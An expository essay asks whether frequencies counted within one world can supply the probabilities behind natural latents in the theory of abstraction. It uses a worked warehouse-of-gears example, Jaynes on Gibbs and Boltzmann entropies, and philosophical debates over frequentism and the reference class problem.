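# Can frequencies within one world supply the probabilities behind natural abstractions?

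## Why does a theory of abstraction need probabilities, and whose are they?

An abstraction is a short summary that stands in for something complicated. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, but a person deciding whether to wear a coat needs only one number, the temperature. Words such as "dog" and "chair" also summarize things that differ in countless details. People mostly agree about which things are dogs, and a small child picks up the word from a handful of examples, so some summaries seem much easier to arrive at than others.

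John Wentworth, an independent researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of Daniel Filan's AI-risk research podcast AXRP, he described it as the claim that many different kinds of mind acting in the same physical world will arrive at roughly the same abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turned part of the idea into definitions and theorems in *Natural Latents*.

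Those definitions are stated entirely in terms of probabilities. A probability distribution assigns weights to many possible states of the world, but only one of them is actual. Anyone who accepts the mathematics and thinks temperature is a real feature of gases therefore has to explain where the weights come from.

The central term is *latent*, which statisticians use for a variable that a model includes to explain observations and that need not be observed directly. Intelligence, which people infer from test scores, is the textbook example. Here the term also covers everyday objects. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an outside researcher's essay on the programme, points out that even a particular ball is a latent, since a toddler receives a stream of sights and touches and infers the ball from them.

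### Entropy, mutual information and conditional independence

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who has learned Y.

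The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and calls out the result over a bad telephone line, and the listener hears the wrong result one time in ten. The listener's uncertainty is 1 bit before the call and 0.47 bits after it, so the call carried 0.53 bits about the coin.

A second listener hears the result over another line, which is equally bad but whose errors are independent of those on the first. The two listeners hear the same result 82 per cent of the time, and one report carries 0.32 bits of information about the other. But one report doesn't help someone who saw the coin land to guess the other, because the chance of a mistake on either line is one in ten, whatever happened on the other. The reports are *conditionally independent* given the coin. In general, X and Y are conditionally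 independent given Z when p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z) for all values, or equivalently when the mutual information between X and Y given Z is zero.

### What makes a latent natural

Wentworth and Lorell consider a system with parts X₁ to Xₙ and put two conditions on a latent variable Λ. *Mediation* holds when the parts are independent given Λ. *Redundancy* holds when one can work out Λ from any one part alone. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent* over those parts.

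Each condition has an approximate form. The redundancy error is the largest of the conditional entropies H(Λ|Xᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing the least informative part. The mediation error is how much the true joint distribution differs from the one that would hold if the parts were independent given Λ, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the telephone example, the coin mediates perfectly between the two listeners, but it is a poor natural latent because either report alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about how the coin fell. If each line failed only one time in a million, that uncertainty would shrink to about 0.00002 bits, and the coin would be a natural latent for nearly any purpose.

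Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium. The parts are chunks of the gas that lie well apart, each with the exact positions and velocities of its molecules. The temperature satisfies redundancy because measuring any one chunk gives the same precise estimate of it. It also satisfies mediation. Chaotic collisions have scrambled whatever the chunks' molecular details once had in common, so given the temperature, the details of one chunk are useless for guessing those of another. Both conditions depend on the choice of parts. Redundancy fails for single molecules, because one molecule gives a very poor estimate of the temperature, and mediation fails for chunks that touch, because they share details at the boundary that the temperature does not account for.

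If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. In the exact case, redundancy means there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any one value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are also always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So each value of Λ determines exactly one value of Λ′.

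A natural latent is redundant, so it is a function of *every* mediator over the same parts. Suppose Alice describes the gas by its temperature, while Bob describes it by the temperature and the position of each molecule in the left-hand chunk. Bob's description also mediates between the chunks, though it includes unnecessary detail, and Alice's is a function of it. If both used natural latents, each latent would be a function of the other, as degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit are, and in that sense the natural latent is unique. Conversely, X₁ and X₂ are each trivially a mediator between X₁ and X₂, so a latent that is a function of every mediator must be a function of each part, which is what redundancy means. Natural latents are therefore the only mediators guaranteed to be a function of every other mediator.

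These results also hold approximately, with errors that add up. For two parts, the remaining uncertainty about a redundant latent, given a mediator, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. The results must hold approximately to be useful. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"*, a June 2026 post, explains that generic distributions have no exact natural latent, and its sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, adds that one per cent of noise is enough to destroy one that exists.

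### The distribution behind the conditions

Every condition in the definition of a natural latent is stated in terms of probabilities, so none can be checked against a list of facts alone. Independence is an equation between probabilities. Being able to work out Λ from one part means that a conditional entropy is zero or small, and entropies are calculated from probabilities.

Different distributions over the same parts can have different natural latents. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal companion to the mathematics, illustrates this with the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. When this tendency is weak, distant regions are already independent, so no latent is needed to make them so. When it is strong, most of the magnets settle on a common direction, which is then the natural latent over distant regions.

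Since there is only one world, one extreme choice is to put all the probability on what actually happened. Every entropy and every mutual information is then zero. The chunks of gas are independent whether or not one knows the temperature, and one can work out the temperature from any chunk, or from nothing. Because no quantity varies under this distribution, every quantity passes both tests, so the tests are no use for distinguishing temperature from other quantities.

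So the theory needs a distribution with some spread in it, and because the theorem compares two agents, it also needs an assumption about how their distributions relate. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to their observations, though they may explain them by quite different latents. They call this Agreement on Observables. Even a small departure from it can change the natural latent. In an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), they describe a channel that takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and gives a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰ to the hypothesis that the two are unrelated. Bob's probabilities are reversed. The divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with the size of the channel, yet the natural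 latent is the whole million-bit string for Alice and empty for Bob.

Alice and Bob do hold very different views about the channel, so one could fairly reply that nobody should expect them to share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell partly accept this reply and consider several repairs. They found that building the latent by redrawing each part at random given the others does keep the two agents' latents close, though with a bound that they call mediocre and that worsens as the number of parts grows. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* develops a version for two idealised reasoners who each look for the shortest description of the same data, so that description lengths take the place of probabilities. A more relevant suggestion here is to assume that the environment follows some "true distribution" and let both agents look for latents that are natural over it. Wentworth and Lorell leave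 open what would make a distribution the true one.

### Wentworth's answer: the observer's

In the AXRP interview, Filan says he thinks physics is deterministic, so given the past there is only one way things could go. He asks why anything in such a world should have probabilities.

Wentworth's answer begins with the limits of measurement. Someone measuring a billiard ball's position with a ruler can locate it to within perhaps a tenth of a millimetre, and can't detect an error of a nanometre. The balls' motion is chaotic, so such errors grow. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction. If we assume as a rule of thumb that uncertainty about position doubles too, a nanometre error grows to a millimetre in about twenty collisions. Soon afterwards the observer has no idea where the balls are.

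Filan objects that deterministic physics, as he understands it, never maps two different states to the same later state, so no information is ever lost. Wentworth agrees, but says that information is lost between the table and the observer, because many states of the table produce the same perception. Filan then points out that he too is part of the physical world, and asks why his own body isn't an excellent record of the balls if chaos makes everything depend so delicately on everything else. Wentworth replies that chaos makes the present depend on finer and finer details of the past, but ten bits of present state can hold only ten bits of information about those details. He adds that a person has far fewer atoms than the rest of the universe, and so cannot encode the state of all the others unless their arrangement is extremely simple. Filan wonders whether it might be, since physicists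 believe the universe began in a state of low entropy. The two drop the subject there, but the worry seems answerable, since a low-entropy beginning still leaves a huge number of possible arrangements, though fewer than a high-entropy one.

This explains well why an observer inside a deterministic world is uncertain, but it explains less well which distribution describes the uncertainty. Chaos amplifies a spread that is already there in the observer's knowledge of the starting point. The details of that initial spread may hardly matter, because a few dozen collisions will smear almost any spread over the whole table. This is plausible for the molecules of a gas, and it accounts well for mediation. But collisions don't change the total energy of an isolated gas, so they leave the observer's initial distribution over the energy, and so over the temperature, unchanged. The temperature is the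 natural latent in this case. Wentworth and Lorell's own account of the gas uses chaos to explain the independence of the chunks, but it gets the spread over temperatures from the remark that we might be uncertain about the temperature before we look.

Asked what "information" could mean in a deterministic world, Wentworth proposes a test. Filan guesses where the balls on a table are, someone else measures their positions to the nanometre, and the mutual information between guesses and measurements is computed. The test is sensible, but mutual information is an average. One guess about one table gives only a score for that guess, so an average needs many guesses, about many tables or about one table at many moments. The test therefore relies on a count of actual cases as well as the observer's uncertainty.

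### Why agents with subjective probabilities agree

Wentworth develops the observer's side further in his essay *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*. The title refers to crab-shaped animals, which evolution has produced several times from different ancestors. A biologist who believed that they all shared a recent crab ancestor would be puzzled by their deep differences but not by their similarity. Once she learned that the lineages were separate, she would need to explain the similarity instead.

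He argues that the same is true of probability. He accepts the Bayesian view that probabilities express an agent's information, and prefers it to frequentism, which defines them as frequencies in repeatable independent experiments. He objects that frequentism relies on a slightly circular notion of "independent experiment" and has to make sense of experiments that could be repeated but never are. The Bayesian view easily explains why people's probabilities differ, but not why they agree so much. Nearly everyone expects a six-sided die to show a two about one time in six. The rules of Bayesian reasoning allow an "anti-inductive" agent, who grows more confident with every sunrise that the sun will not rise the next day. Yet people converge on models that are not anti-inductive.

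The essay leaves the answer for another occasion, though Wentworth gives its usual form, which is that there is some structure in the world that people recognise because recognising it serves a wide range of goals. A reader of the essay pressed the point further, arguing that if temperature is a product of our ignorance of the molecules, then by the same reasoning so is an orange. They added that it would be strange to say that oranges would go away if we became fully certain about them. The objection has some force against natural latents as defined because, as noted above, an observer who was certain of everything would have a distribution with no spread, and no abstraction would stand out from any other quantity.

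### Reading the distribution off the world

Suppose, then, that the probabilities describe the world itself. There is only one world, but it contains many dogs, regions of gas and moments. A *within-world frequency* is the share of such instances that have a given property, and these frequencies might supply the probabilities the theory needs. This proposal resembles frequentism but is stricter, because it counts only instances that exist. The examples in *Natural Latents: The Concepts* already have the kinds of structure the proposal needs, but the essay checks them against the reader's intuitive model of the world and doesn't count instances.

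The example of dogs suggests counting over similar objects. A single dog may have three legs, so it is not a reliable guide to dogs in general, and the essay instead takes large random sets of a thousand or ten thousand dogs as its parts. To replace the distribution, a count would have to show how often every combination of features occurs, since mediation and redundancy are both claims about combinations. It would also need a rule for which objects to include, and that rule should not rely on the concept of a dog, because the exercise was meant to produce that concept.

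The examples of the gas and the magnet suggest averaging over regions, treating each region as a separate sample. This works only if the regions are far enough apart to be nearly independent given the latent, statistically alike, and numerous enough for the averages to stabilize.

An isolated gas observed at widely separated times suggests that averages over a system's history could supply the probabilities. The gas's energy can be computed from its state at any one moment, and given the energy, its later state is independent of its earlier one. A long record could replace the probability distribution if its averages approach fixed values that do not depend on where the gas started. Many systems fail this condition, such as one with a component that almost never changes while everything else keeps changing.

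If frequencies within one world could supply the probabilities, the main gain would be that we no longer had to assume Agreement on Observables. Two observers who counted the same things in the same way would get the same table, and the theorem would then apply to them whatever latents they preferred. The puzzle about convergence would also have a rough answer, since people would agree about dice because they had all seen samples of the same rolls. Mediation and redundancy would be facts about tallies that hold or fail whether or not anyone has done the tallying, which is what people want if they think of abstractions as features of the world. The same wish lies behind a remark in the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update*, that energy is conserved even in parts of the universe humans will never see, and that this limits what sort of agent could function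 there.

### A warehouse of gears

Suppose a warehouse holds 10,000 gears, all of the same alloy, cast in equal numbers from four moulds, A to D. The moulds were meant to be identical, but gears from mould A have teeth 5.0 mm wide, those from B 5.1 mm, from C 5.2 mm and from D 5.3 mm. Each tooth also differs from its mould's width by its own random amount, typically 0.01 mm. Nobody has labelled the gears.

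Let the parts be the teeth of a gear, and let the latent be the mould it came from. A clerk who measures one tooth to the nearest tenth of a millimetre will identify the wrong mould less than once in a million times, so redundancy very nearly holds. Among the 2,500 gears from any one mould, the width of a tooth is unrelated to the width of its neighbour, so mediation holds too. The mould is therefore a natural latent over the teeth. It is an *instance-level latent*, meaning that it takes different values in different gears within the same warehouse.

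The clerk can tell that the widths of the teeth are related without knowing that moulds exist. Of the 10,000 gears, 2,500 have a first tooth that rounds to 5.1 mm, and 2,500 have a second tooth that does. If the two widths were unrelated, about 625 gears would have both, but 2,500 do. The mutual information between the teeth is 2 bits, which is also the entropy of a choice among four equally common moulds. Among gears from the same mould, the mutual information is almost zero. Every probability in these calculations is a share of the gears on the shelves.

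## How would counting similar objects replace a distribution over worlds?

The gear calculation works for any set of similar objects. We first choose the instances. Deciding which objects belong in the count is hard in general, but for now we use the 10,000 gears in the warehouse. Next, we split every instance into parts in the same way, so that the first part of one gear corresponds to the first part of another. We write down a record for each part and count how many instances show each combination of records. If n(x₁, x₂) of the N instances have record x₁ for the first part and x₂ for the second, that combination gets the weight n(x₁, x₂)/N. These weights make up the *empirical distribution*, in which every observed instance counts for 1/N. Finally, we propose a latent by labeling every instance, and calculate the mediation and redundancy errors from the weights as if they were probabilities.

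A distribution over worlds gives weights to the different ways the whole warehouse could have turned out. The empirical distribution instead gives weights to the gears that are in it, so the variation that the theory of natural latents needs comes from differences among those gears.

### Measuring the gears roughly

Suppose each gear has 24 teeth, and a casting seam divides it into left and right halves of 12 teeth each. For each half, the clerk records the average tooth width to the nearest tenth of a millimetre and whether the rim has a burr, a ragged scrap of metal left by the mould. About 50% of the halves have a burr, and a burr on the left half doesn't change the chance of one on the right.

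A half can have eight different records (four widths, with or without a burr), so a gear could show any of 64 combinations. Only 16 occur, because the two halves of a gear always have the same width. For the 2,500 gears from mould B, the count might look like this:

| | Burr on the right | No burr on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Burr on the left | 640 | 610 |
| No burr on the left | 615 | 635 |

If the mould is the proposed latent, the redundancy error is zero because the width of either half identifies the mould, as it does with single teeth. With two parts, the mediation error is the mutual information between them given the mould. If the burrs were exactly independent among these gears, the top left cell would hold 627.5 gears. Counts must be whole numbers, so an exact match is impossible, and the actual count is off by about a dozen, which gives a mutual information of 0.0003 bits. If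 the other moulds give similar figures, then the mould, with its 2 bits of entropy, is an approximate natural latent over the halves as well as the teeth. Mediation will almost never hold exactly in a table of counts, even when the parts are unconnected, so the recipe depends on the theorems' tolerance for small errors.

The recipe can also replace a prior, the distribution a Bayesian starts from. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who considers every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which for coin flips is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. They calculate that someone who has seen the whole second batch has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the median of the first.

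Counting could give a similar result if a mint had struck 10,000 coins with biases spread evenly from 0 to 1 and someone flipped each one 2,000 times. The two batches would have different medians for about 180 of the coins, nearly all of them close to fair. The population of coins would replace Carol's uncertainty, but only if the mint exists. If Carol's coin is the only one of its kind, it has a single bias, and counting its flips cannot produce a spread of biases.

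### Measuring them finely

With better callipers, the clerk can record the widths of all twelve teeth on each half to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre. Two gears from the same mould will then agree on a given tooth about three times in a hundred, and on all twelve teeth of the left half about once in 4 × 10¹⁸. The warehouse contains only about 12 million pairs of gears that share a mould, so in practice no two left halves have the same record, and no two right halves do either.

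The table now has 10,000 rows, one for each left record, and 10,000 columns, one for each right record. Each row and each column contains exactly one gear. Suppose each gear also has a serial number from 1 to 10,000, and we test it as a latent.

Redundancy holds exactly because each row contains one gear, so either the left or the right record alone identifies the gear and its serial number. Mediation also holds exactly. Each serial number has only one left record and one right record, so once the serial number is known, neither record can vary and the two are independent. The serial number is therefore an exact natural latent, with an entropy of log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Any other exact natural latent in this table is a relabelling of the serial number, since natural latents are unique up to relabelling.

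The mould still satisfies redundancy, since anyone can read it off the widths. But learning the left record of one of the 2,500 gears from mould B identifies that gear, and so reveals its right record. Given the mould, the mutual information between the halves is therefore the whole entropy of the left record among those gears, log₂ 2,500, or about 11.3 bits. Mediation fails by that amount. The halves share 13.3 bits in all, and the mould accounts for only 2 of them.

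| Record for each half | Latent | Entropy (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width to 0.1 mm, and burr | Mould | 2 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Width to 0.1 mm, and burr | Serial number | 13.3 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Twelve widths to 0.001 mm | Mould | 2 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Twelve widths to 0.001 mm | Serial number | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |

Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the parts are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint between them. In an ideal gas, the approximate version of that constraint is that every chunk gives the same temperature. In the clerk's fine table, the constraint only pairs each left half with one right half, and it holds because no record occurs twice.

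None of this depends on the gears having anything in common. If someone paired 10,000 pebbles with 10,000 postcards at random and described each object in enough detail that no two descriptions agreed, the table would look just like the clerk's, and its natural latent would be the number of the pair. The table would look the same if each postcard were a perfect photograph of its pebble. Counting uses only whether two records are identical, so the table doesn't show that a width of 5.012 mm is close to 5.013 mm and far from 5.312 mm.

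### Can the warehouse justify a choice of resolution?

If the foundry kept casting gears, every combination of fine records would eventually recur in its proper proportion, and the mould would mediate again. But the warehouse would need more than 6 × 10³⁸ gears, because the 24 widths of a gear have about that many typical combinations for each mould. At a hundred grams each, the gears would weigh more than ten million times as much as the Sun.

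For any stock that could exist, then, the counts alone are not enough. The clerk can round the measurements, as before. She can smooth the table by spreading each gear's count over nearby widths, which requires deciding which widths count as nearby. Or she can adopt a model class, for instance by assuming that the teeth from each mould scatter independently around a common width in a bell curve, and fit the curves to the data. All of these remedies use information about how records resemble one another, and all can give the wrong answer if she sets them badly. For example, rounding to the nearest millimetre makes every gear identical, so the table no longer shows any difference between the moulds.

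Could the clerk defend her choice without leaving the warehouse? She could try many resolutions and see whether the answer settles. Suppose the record is just the average tooth width of each half, which strays from the mould's width by about 0.003 mm. The information that the two halves share, as counted from the 10,000 gears, then changes with the rounding roughly as follows:

| Average width rounded to | Shared information (bits) |
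|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0 |
| 0.1 mm | 2.0 |
| 0.01 mm | 2.0 |
| 0.001 mm | 2.1 |
| 0.0001 mm | 4.6 |
| 0.000001 mm | 12.8 |

The figure stays close to 2 bits from a tenth of a millimetre down to a thousandth, because the moulds differ from each other far more than gears from the same mould do. Since that is a fact about the foundry, the clerk would be right to take the 2 bits seriously. At finer settings the figure climbs towards 13.3 bits, the value it reaches when no two records agree.

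Suppose instead that a foundry had used one mould, which wore slowly, so that the widths grew from 5.0 to 5.3 mm over the production run. The counted information would be a little under 2 bits at a resolution of a tenth of a millimetre, nearly 4 at a hundredth and higher still at a thousandth, without levelling off in between. The halves would still have the state of the mould on the day of casting in common, but the counts would not favour any particular way of dividing that state into categories.

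Another test is to divide the stock at random into two lots of 5,000 gears and make a table for each. With rough measurements, the same 16 combinations appear in both lots, each with about 312 gears, give or take a couple of dozen. With fine measurements, the two tables have no combination in common. The rough table from one lot can therefore be used to predict the other, but the fine table is useless for this. This check, called cross-validation, distinguishes the mould from the serial number using only actual gears.

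I think this is the best answer available from inside the warehouse, though the clerk still has to decide how well one table must predict the other and split the stock at random. If the mould had worn, splitting the stock by date would give two tables that differed. A bigger warehouse would also support a finer table, so the resolution that passes the test depends on the number of gears as well as their properties.

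She also chose what to measure. Wentworth and Lorell face a similar question about dogs, which one could compare by genome, face or bark. They look for clusters that come out much the same whichever properties one uses. A reader replied that this only compares properties we already know are relevant to dogs. The reply seems right, but agreement among many properties is still some evidence, because we wouldn't expect carelessly chosen properties to agree.

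### Boltzmann's molecules and Gibbs's gases

Physicists have long had both kinds of distribution for a gas. Ludwig Boltzmann's describes single molecules. A molecule's state is a point in a six-dimensional space, with three numbers for its position and three for its momentum. Brown and Mackey's *Gibbs versus Boltzmann* describes how Boltzmann followed a large number of identical particles as they moved through this space. His distribution can be read as a count over the molecules of a single gas.

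Josiah Willard Gibbs instead represented the entire gas by one point in a space with six dimensions for every molecule. A distribution over that space covers an imagined collection of whole gases, each with all its molecules in definite places. Physicists call this collection an ensemble. If a world contained nothing but the gas, the distribution would be a distribution over worlds.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes compared the two. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, starts from Gibbs's distribution W over all N molecules and derives from it the distribution w for a single molecule, which a count of the molecules in a large gas would normally approximate. He then compares two entropies:

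S_Gibbs = −k ∫ W log W  and  S_Boltzmann = −kN ∫ w log w,

where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second is the entropy of one molecule multiplied by the number of molecules. Jaynes proves that it is never smaller than the first, and that the two are equal only if W is a product of single-molecule distributions, which means that the molecules are independent of one another. Apart from the constant k, the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that would hold if the molecules were independent. That is also the mediation error of a latent that never varies. So Boltzmann's formula gives the right entropy exactly when the molecules need no latent to explain what they have in common.

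Jaynes reports that many physicists accepted this inequality but expected the law of large numbers to make the gap negligible in a large system. He shows that the gap grows in proportion to the size of the system. For a gas in thermal equilibrium, Boltzmann's formula gives the entropy of a fluid with the same temperature and density whose molecules exert no forces on each other. It leaves out the potential energy of the forces between molecules and their effect on the pressure. This hardly matters for a dilute gas, but it matters in a liquid, where these forces hold the molecules together.

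Counting more objects doesn't correct an entropy estimate that ignores correlations between them. Suppose someone glues 100 fair coins together in pairs, side by side with the same face up, and tosses the pairs. About half of the coins will land heads, so a person who counts single coins will put the entropy at 1 bit per coin, or 100 bits. But each coin always matches its partner, so there are only 50 independent tosses and the joint state has an entropy of 50 bits. With 200 coins, the same method gives 200 bits, while the joint state has 100. The law of large numbers guarantees that the share of heads will be close to a half with or without the glue, so that share can't be used to detect the correlation.

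Counting pairs instead of coins would give the right answer, since about half of the pairs show two heads and the rest two tails. An instance has to be large enough to include the parts that depend on one another. The clerk's table captures dependence between the halves of a gear, but it would miss dependence between gears. For example, if the foundry had used its moulds in strict rotation, someone who counted gears one at a time would need 20,000 bits to list the moulds in order of casting, while someone who noticed the rotation would need only 2 bits, to say which mould came first.

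Enlarging the instances leaves fewer of them to count, though. Runs of a hundred gears would reveal the rotation, but the warehouse contains only 100 separate runs of that length. In a liquid, each molecule influences its neighbours, which influence their own neighbours, so the instances have to be droplets much wider than the reach of that influence. Droplets of that size have so many possible states that no two will match, so they run into the serial-number problem unless the observer describes them coarsely. If the whole liquid is treated as a single instance, that instance has a weight of 1 and every entropy is zero.

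Physicists have also had to accept that entropy depends on a choice of description. Grad (1961), in *The Many Faces of Entropy*, argues that a set of comparable entropies assigns a value only to "a selected mathematical description" of a system. A more detailed description can capture more order and so should have a lower entropy. Jaynes gives the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt, whose entropy is a function of temperature and pressure in one set of experiments and of temperature, strain and electric polarization in another. He concludes that it is meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy before saying which quantities define its state. Once an experimenter has chosen them, she can measure the entropy and others can check her result. Similarly, once the clerk has chosen how to round, she can count and others can check her counts.

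Jaynes also interprets Gibbs's ensemble in a way that comes close to counting. An experimenter who prepares a gas at a given temperature and volume has no finer control over its molecules, so its exact state varies at random over a large region when she repeats the experiment. The size of that region measures how little control she has. This interpretation refers to actual repetitions, but a million of them would visit only a million states, out of a number with more digits than anyone could write down. The ensemble describes what the repetitions would show if they went on practically forever.

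### Actual and hypothetical frequencies

Philosophers call the two ways of reading such claims *actual* (or finite) *frequentism* and *hypothetical frequentism*, and Steeger (2022) defines both in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*. In actual frequentism, the probability of an attribute in a finite class is the share of the class that has it. In hypothetical frequentism, the probability is the limit that this share would approach if the class were infinite. The clerk is an actual frequentist while she counts what is on the shelves, and a hypothetical frequentist when she says that the mould would mediate perfectly if the foundry kept casting for ever.

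The philosopher Alan Hájek presented fifteen arguments against the actual version in *“Mises Redux” — Redux* (1996) and fifteen more against the hypothetical version in 2009. Several concern the choice of class or events that happen only once, which are problems for any counting scheme. The arguments that matter most for the gears concern which numbers a count can produce.

One objection is that a count yields only fractions. Among 10,000 gears, every frequency is a multiple of 1/10,000, whereas physical theories often assign irrational probabilities. This is a weak objection to using counts in the theory of natural latents, because some multiple of 1/10,000 always lies within 0.00005 of the desired value and the theorems allow for errors. Hájek grants that counting is a good way to approximate such probabilities, and calls actual frequentism "good methodology, bad analysis".

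The complaint that frequencies can mislead is harder to answer. A fair coin tossed ten times gives exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, and people naturally say that the other results depart from the coin's true probability by chance. An actual frequentist cannot say this, because for her the share of heads is the probability. This makes no practical difference for the burrs, where the departure is 0.0003 bits, but the serial number is a much worse case. People want to say that the 11.3 extra bits are an accident of having too few gears, but she has no true distribution to compare the table with. Her best reply is to compare parts of the actual stock with one another, as the clerk did with her two lots. The shares of the four moulds are nearly the same in any large random lot, while the share of any particular fine record is not. She can base her theory on the stable frequencies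 and ignore the rest, without mentioning a true probability.

Hypothetical frequentism deals with the serial number more directly, since all the fine-grained combinations of properties recur in an endless supply of gears. Hájek objects that this requires strange claims, which no experience could test, about what an infinite sequence would be like. The objection is especially damaging here because counting was meant to avoid relying on other possible worlds, and the frequencies in a warehouse that will never exist are facts about such worlds.

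Hájek points out that a limiting frequency also depends on the order of the sequence. If a coin alternates between heads and tails for ever, the share of heads approaches one half. If the same tosses are rearranged so that two heads come before every tail, the share approaches two thirds. The gears in a warehouse have no natural order, which is a problem for limiting frequencies but not for actual ones. Natural latents depend on combinations of properties, and two properties can each have a limiting frequency when their combination has none. Suppose one coin alternates between heads and tails, and a second coin matches it for ten tosses, lands opposite for a hundred, matches it for a thousand, and so on. Each coin lands heads half the time, but the share of tosses on which both land heads keeps swinging between nearly a half and nearly zero.

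Steeger's reply on behalf of hypothetical frequencies seems to me the best one. It treats the limit as an approximate description of the finite class, without using the infinite one. Steeger borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Norton, in which an approximation is an inexact description of a real system, while an idealization is a separate, perhaps fictitious, system that resembles the real one. For example, the ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, which approaches zero as the radius r grows. Zero is then a good approximate description of the ratio for a very large sphere, even though there is no such thing as an infinite sphere.

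Sometimes the infinite system exists, but its value for a property differs from the limit of the finite systems' values. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched further and further in one direction, its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The infinite shape that results is a cylinder, and calculating its ratio from longer and longer finite cylinders gives 2.

On this view, a probability is a limiting value within some chosen tolerance of the actual frequency. It describes roughly stable frequencies in the world and doesn't require infinitely many gears to exist. The problem of order also goes away, because it arises for the infinite sequence and not for the finite class that the limit describes.

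This works well for single attributes. Saying that a gear has a probability of one quarter of coming from mould B describes the stock briefly and accurately. It works less well for the whole table. The raw count of fine records gives 1/10,000 to each combination that occurs and zero to the others. A smooth distribution in which teeth from each mould scatter independently gives almost nothing to any single combination, so the two agree to within 0.0001 in every cell. But the halves share 13.3 bits under the raw count and 2 bits under the smooth distribution. We therefore can't use a cell-by-cell tolerance to choose between the serial number and the mould, because an entropy adds up contributions from an enormous number of cells.

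In the raw count, either half of a gear identifies the record it belongs to. But a broad statement about widths, such as "the left half is above 5.105 mm on average and the right half is below 5.095", has about the frequency that the smooth distribution predicts. The frequencies of broad statements are the ones that stay stable from one lot to another, so an approximation of Steeger's kind has something to approximate, though someone still has to specify which attributes count as broad.

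## Who decides which objects count as the same kind?

So far the clerk has counted every gear in the warehouse and nothing else. Suppose she had counted only the 2,500 gears from mould B. The mould label would then have only one value, so its entropy would be zero. Each half of every gear would have an average tooth width of 5.1 mm, to the nearest tenth, so the two halves would share no information for a latent to explain.

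Suppose she also counts the next room, which holds 10,000 identical pulleys. A pulley has no teeth, so she writes "none" for the tooth width of each half. A label that separates the four moulds and the pulleys has five values, with a share of 1/8 for each mould and 1/2 for the pulleys. Its entropy is 4 × 1/8 × 3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2 bits. The label is a natural latent over the halves, as the mould was when she counted only gears, and has the same entropy. But one of its 2 bits now distinguishes gears from pulleys, and the moulds contribute only the other.

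If the next room held 990,000 pulleys, the label would carry 0.10 bits, including 0.02 bits from the moulds. Anyone who tolerates errors of about a tenth of a bit could then do without the label, even though the gears are the same in all of these cases.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the set of instances behind a frequency its *reference class*. The logician John Venn showed in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, that one person can belong to two classes with conflicting frequencies. In his example, nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, and nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both statistics apply to a consumptive Englishman, but they support opposite conclusions about whether he should go. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who defined probability as a limiting frequency, advised using the narrowest class for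 which reliable statistics exist. That helps if there are records of consumptive Englishmen in Madeira, but a class can be narrowed until it contains one person, and the records run out long before that.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts of probability as well as frequentism. A subjectivist can give the Englishman any probability she likes, but to choose a sensible one she has to decide which statistics should guide it. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also argues that interpreting probabilities as degrees of belief does not remove the difficulty. So Wentworth's observer, whose probabilities express his own information, faces it too.

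Hájek thinks the question of what an event's probability *is* goes away if we treat conditional probability as basic. The Englishman then has one probability of recovery given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, but no unconditional one. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which probability the Englishman should act on.

The same treatment works for the warehouse. "The mould is a natural latent" becomes a complete statement that anyone can check once we add "over the halves of the gears in this room." But counting then offers less than hoped, because it doesn't remove the need for Wentworth and Lorell's assumption of Agreement on Observables. A clerk who counts one room has a different table from a clerk who counts two, so the clerks first need to agree on which rooms to count.

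Reichenbach's advice doesn't help someone looking for abstractions, because the abstraction disappears in the narrowest classes. Restricting the count to mould B is the same as conditioning on the mould, so the mould has nothing left to explain. This also gives a useful picture of a natural latent as something that divides a population into classes that need no further division.

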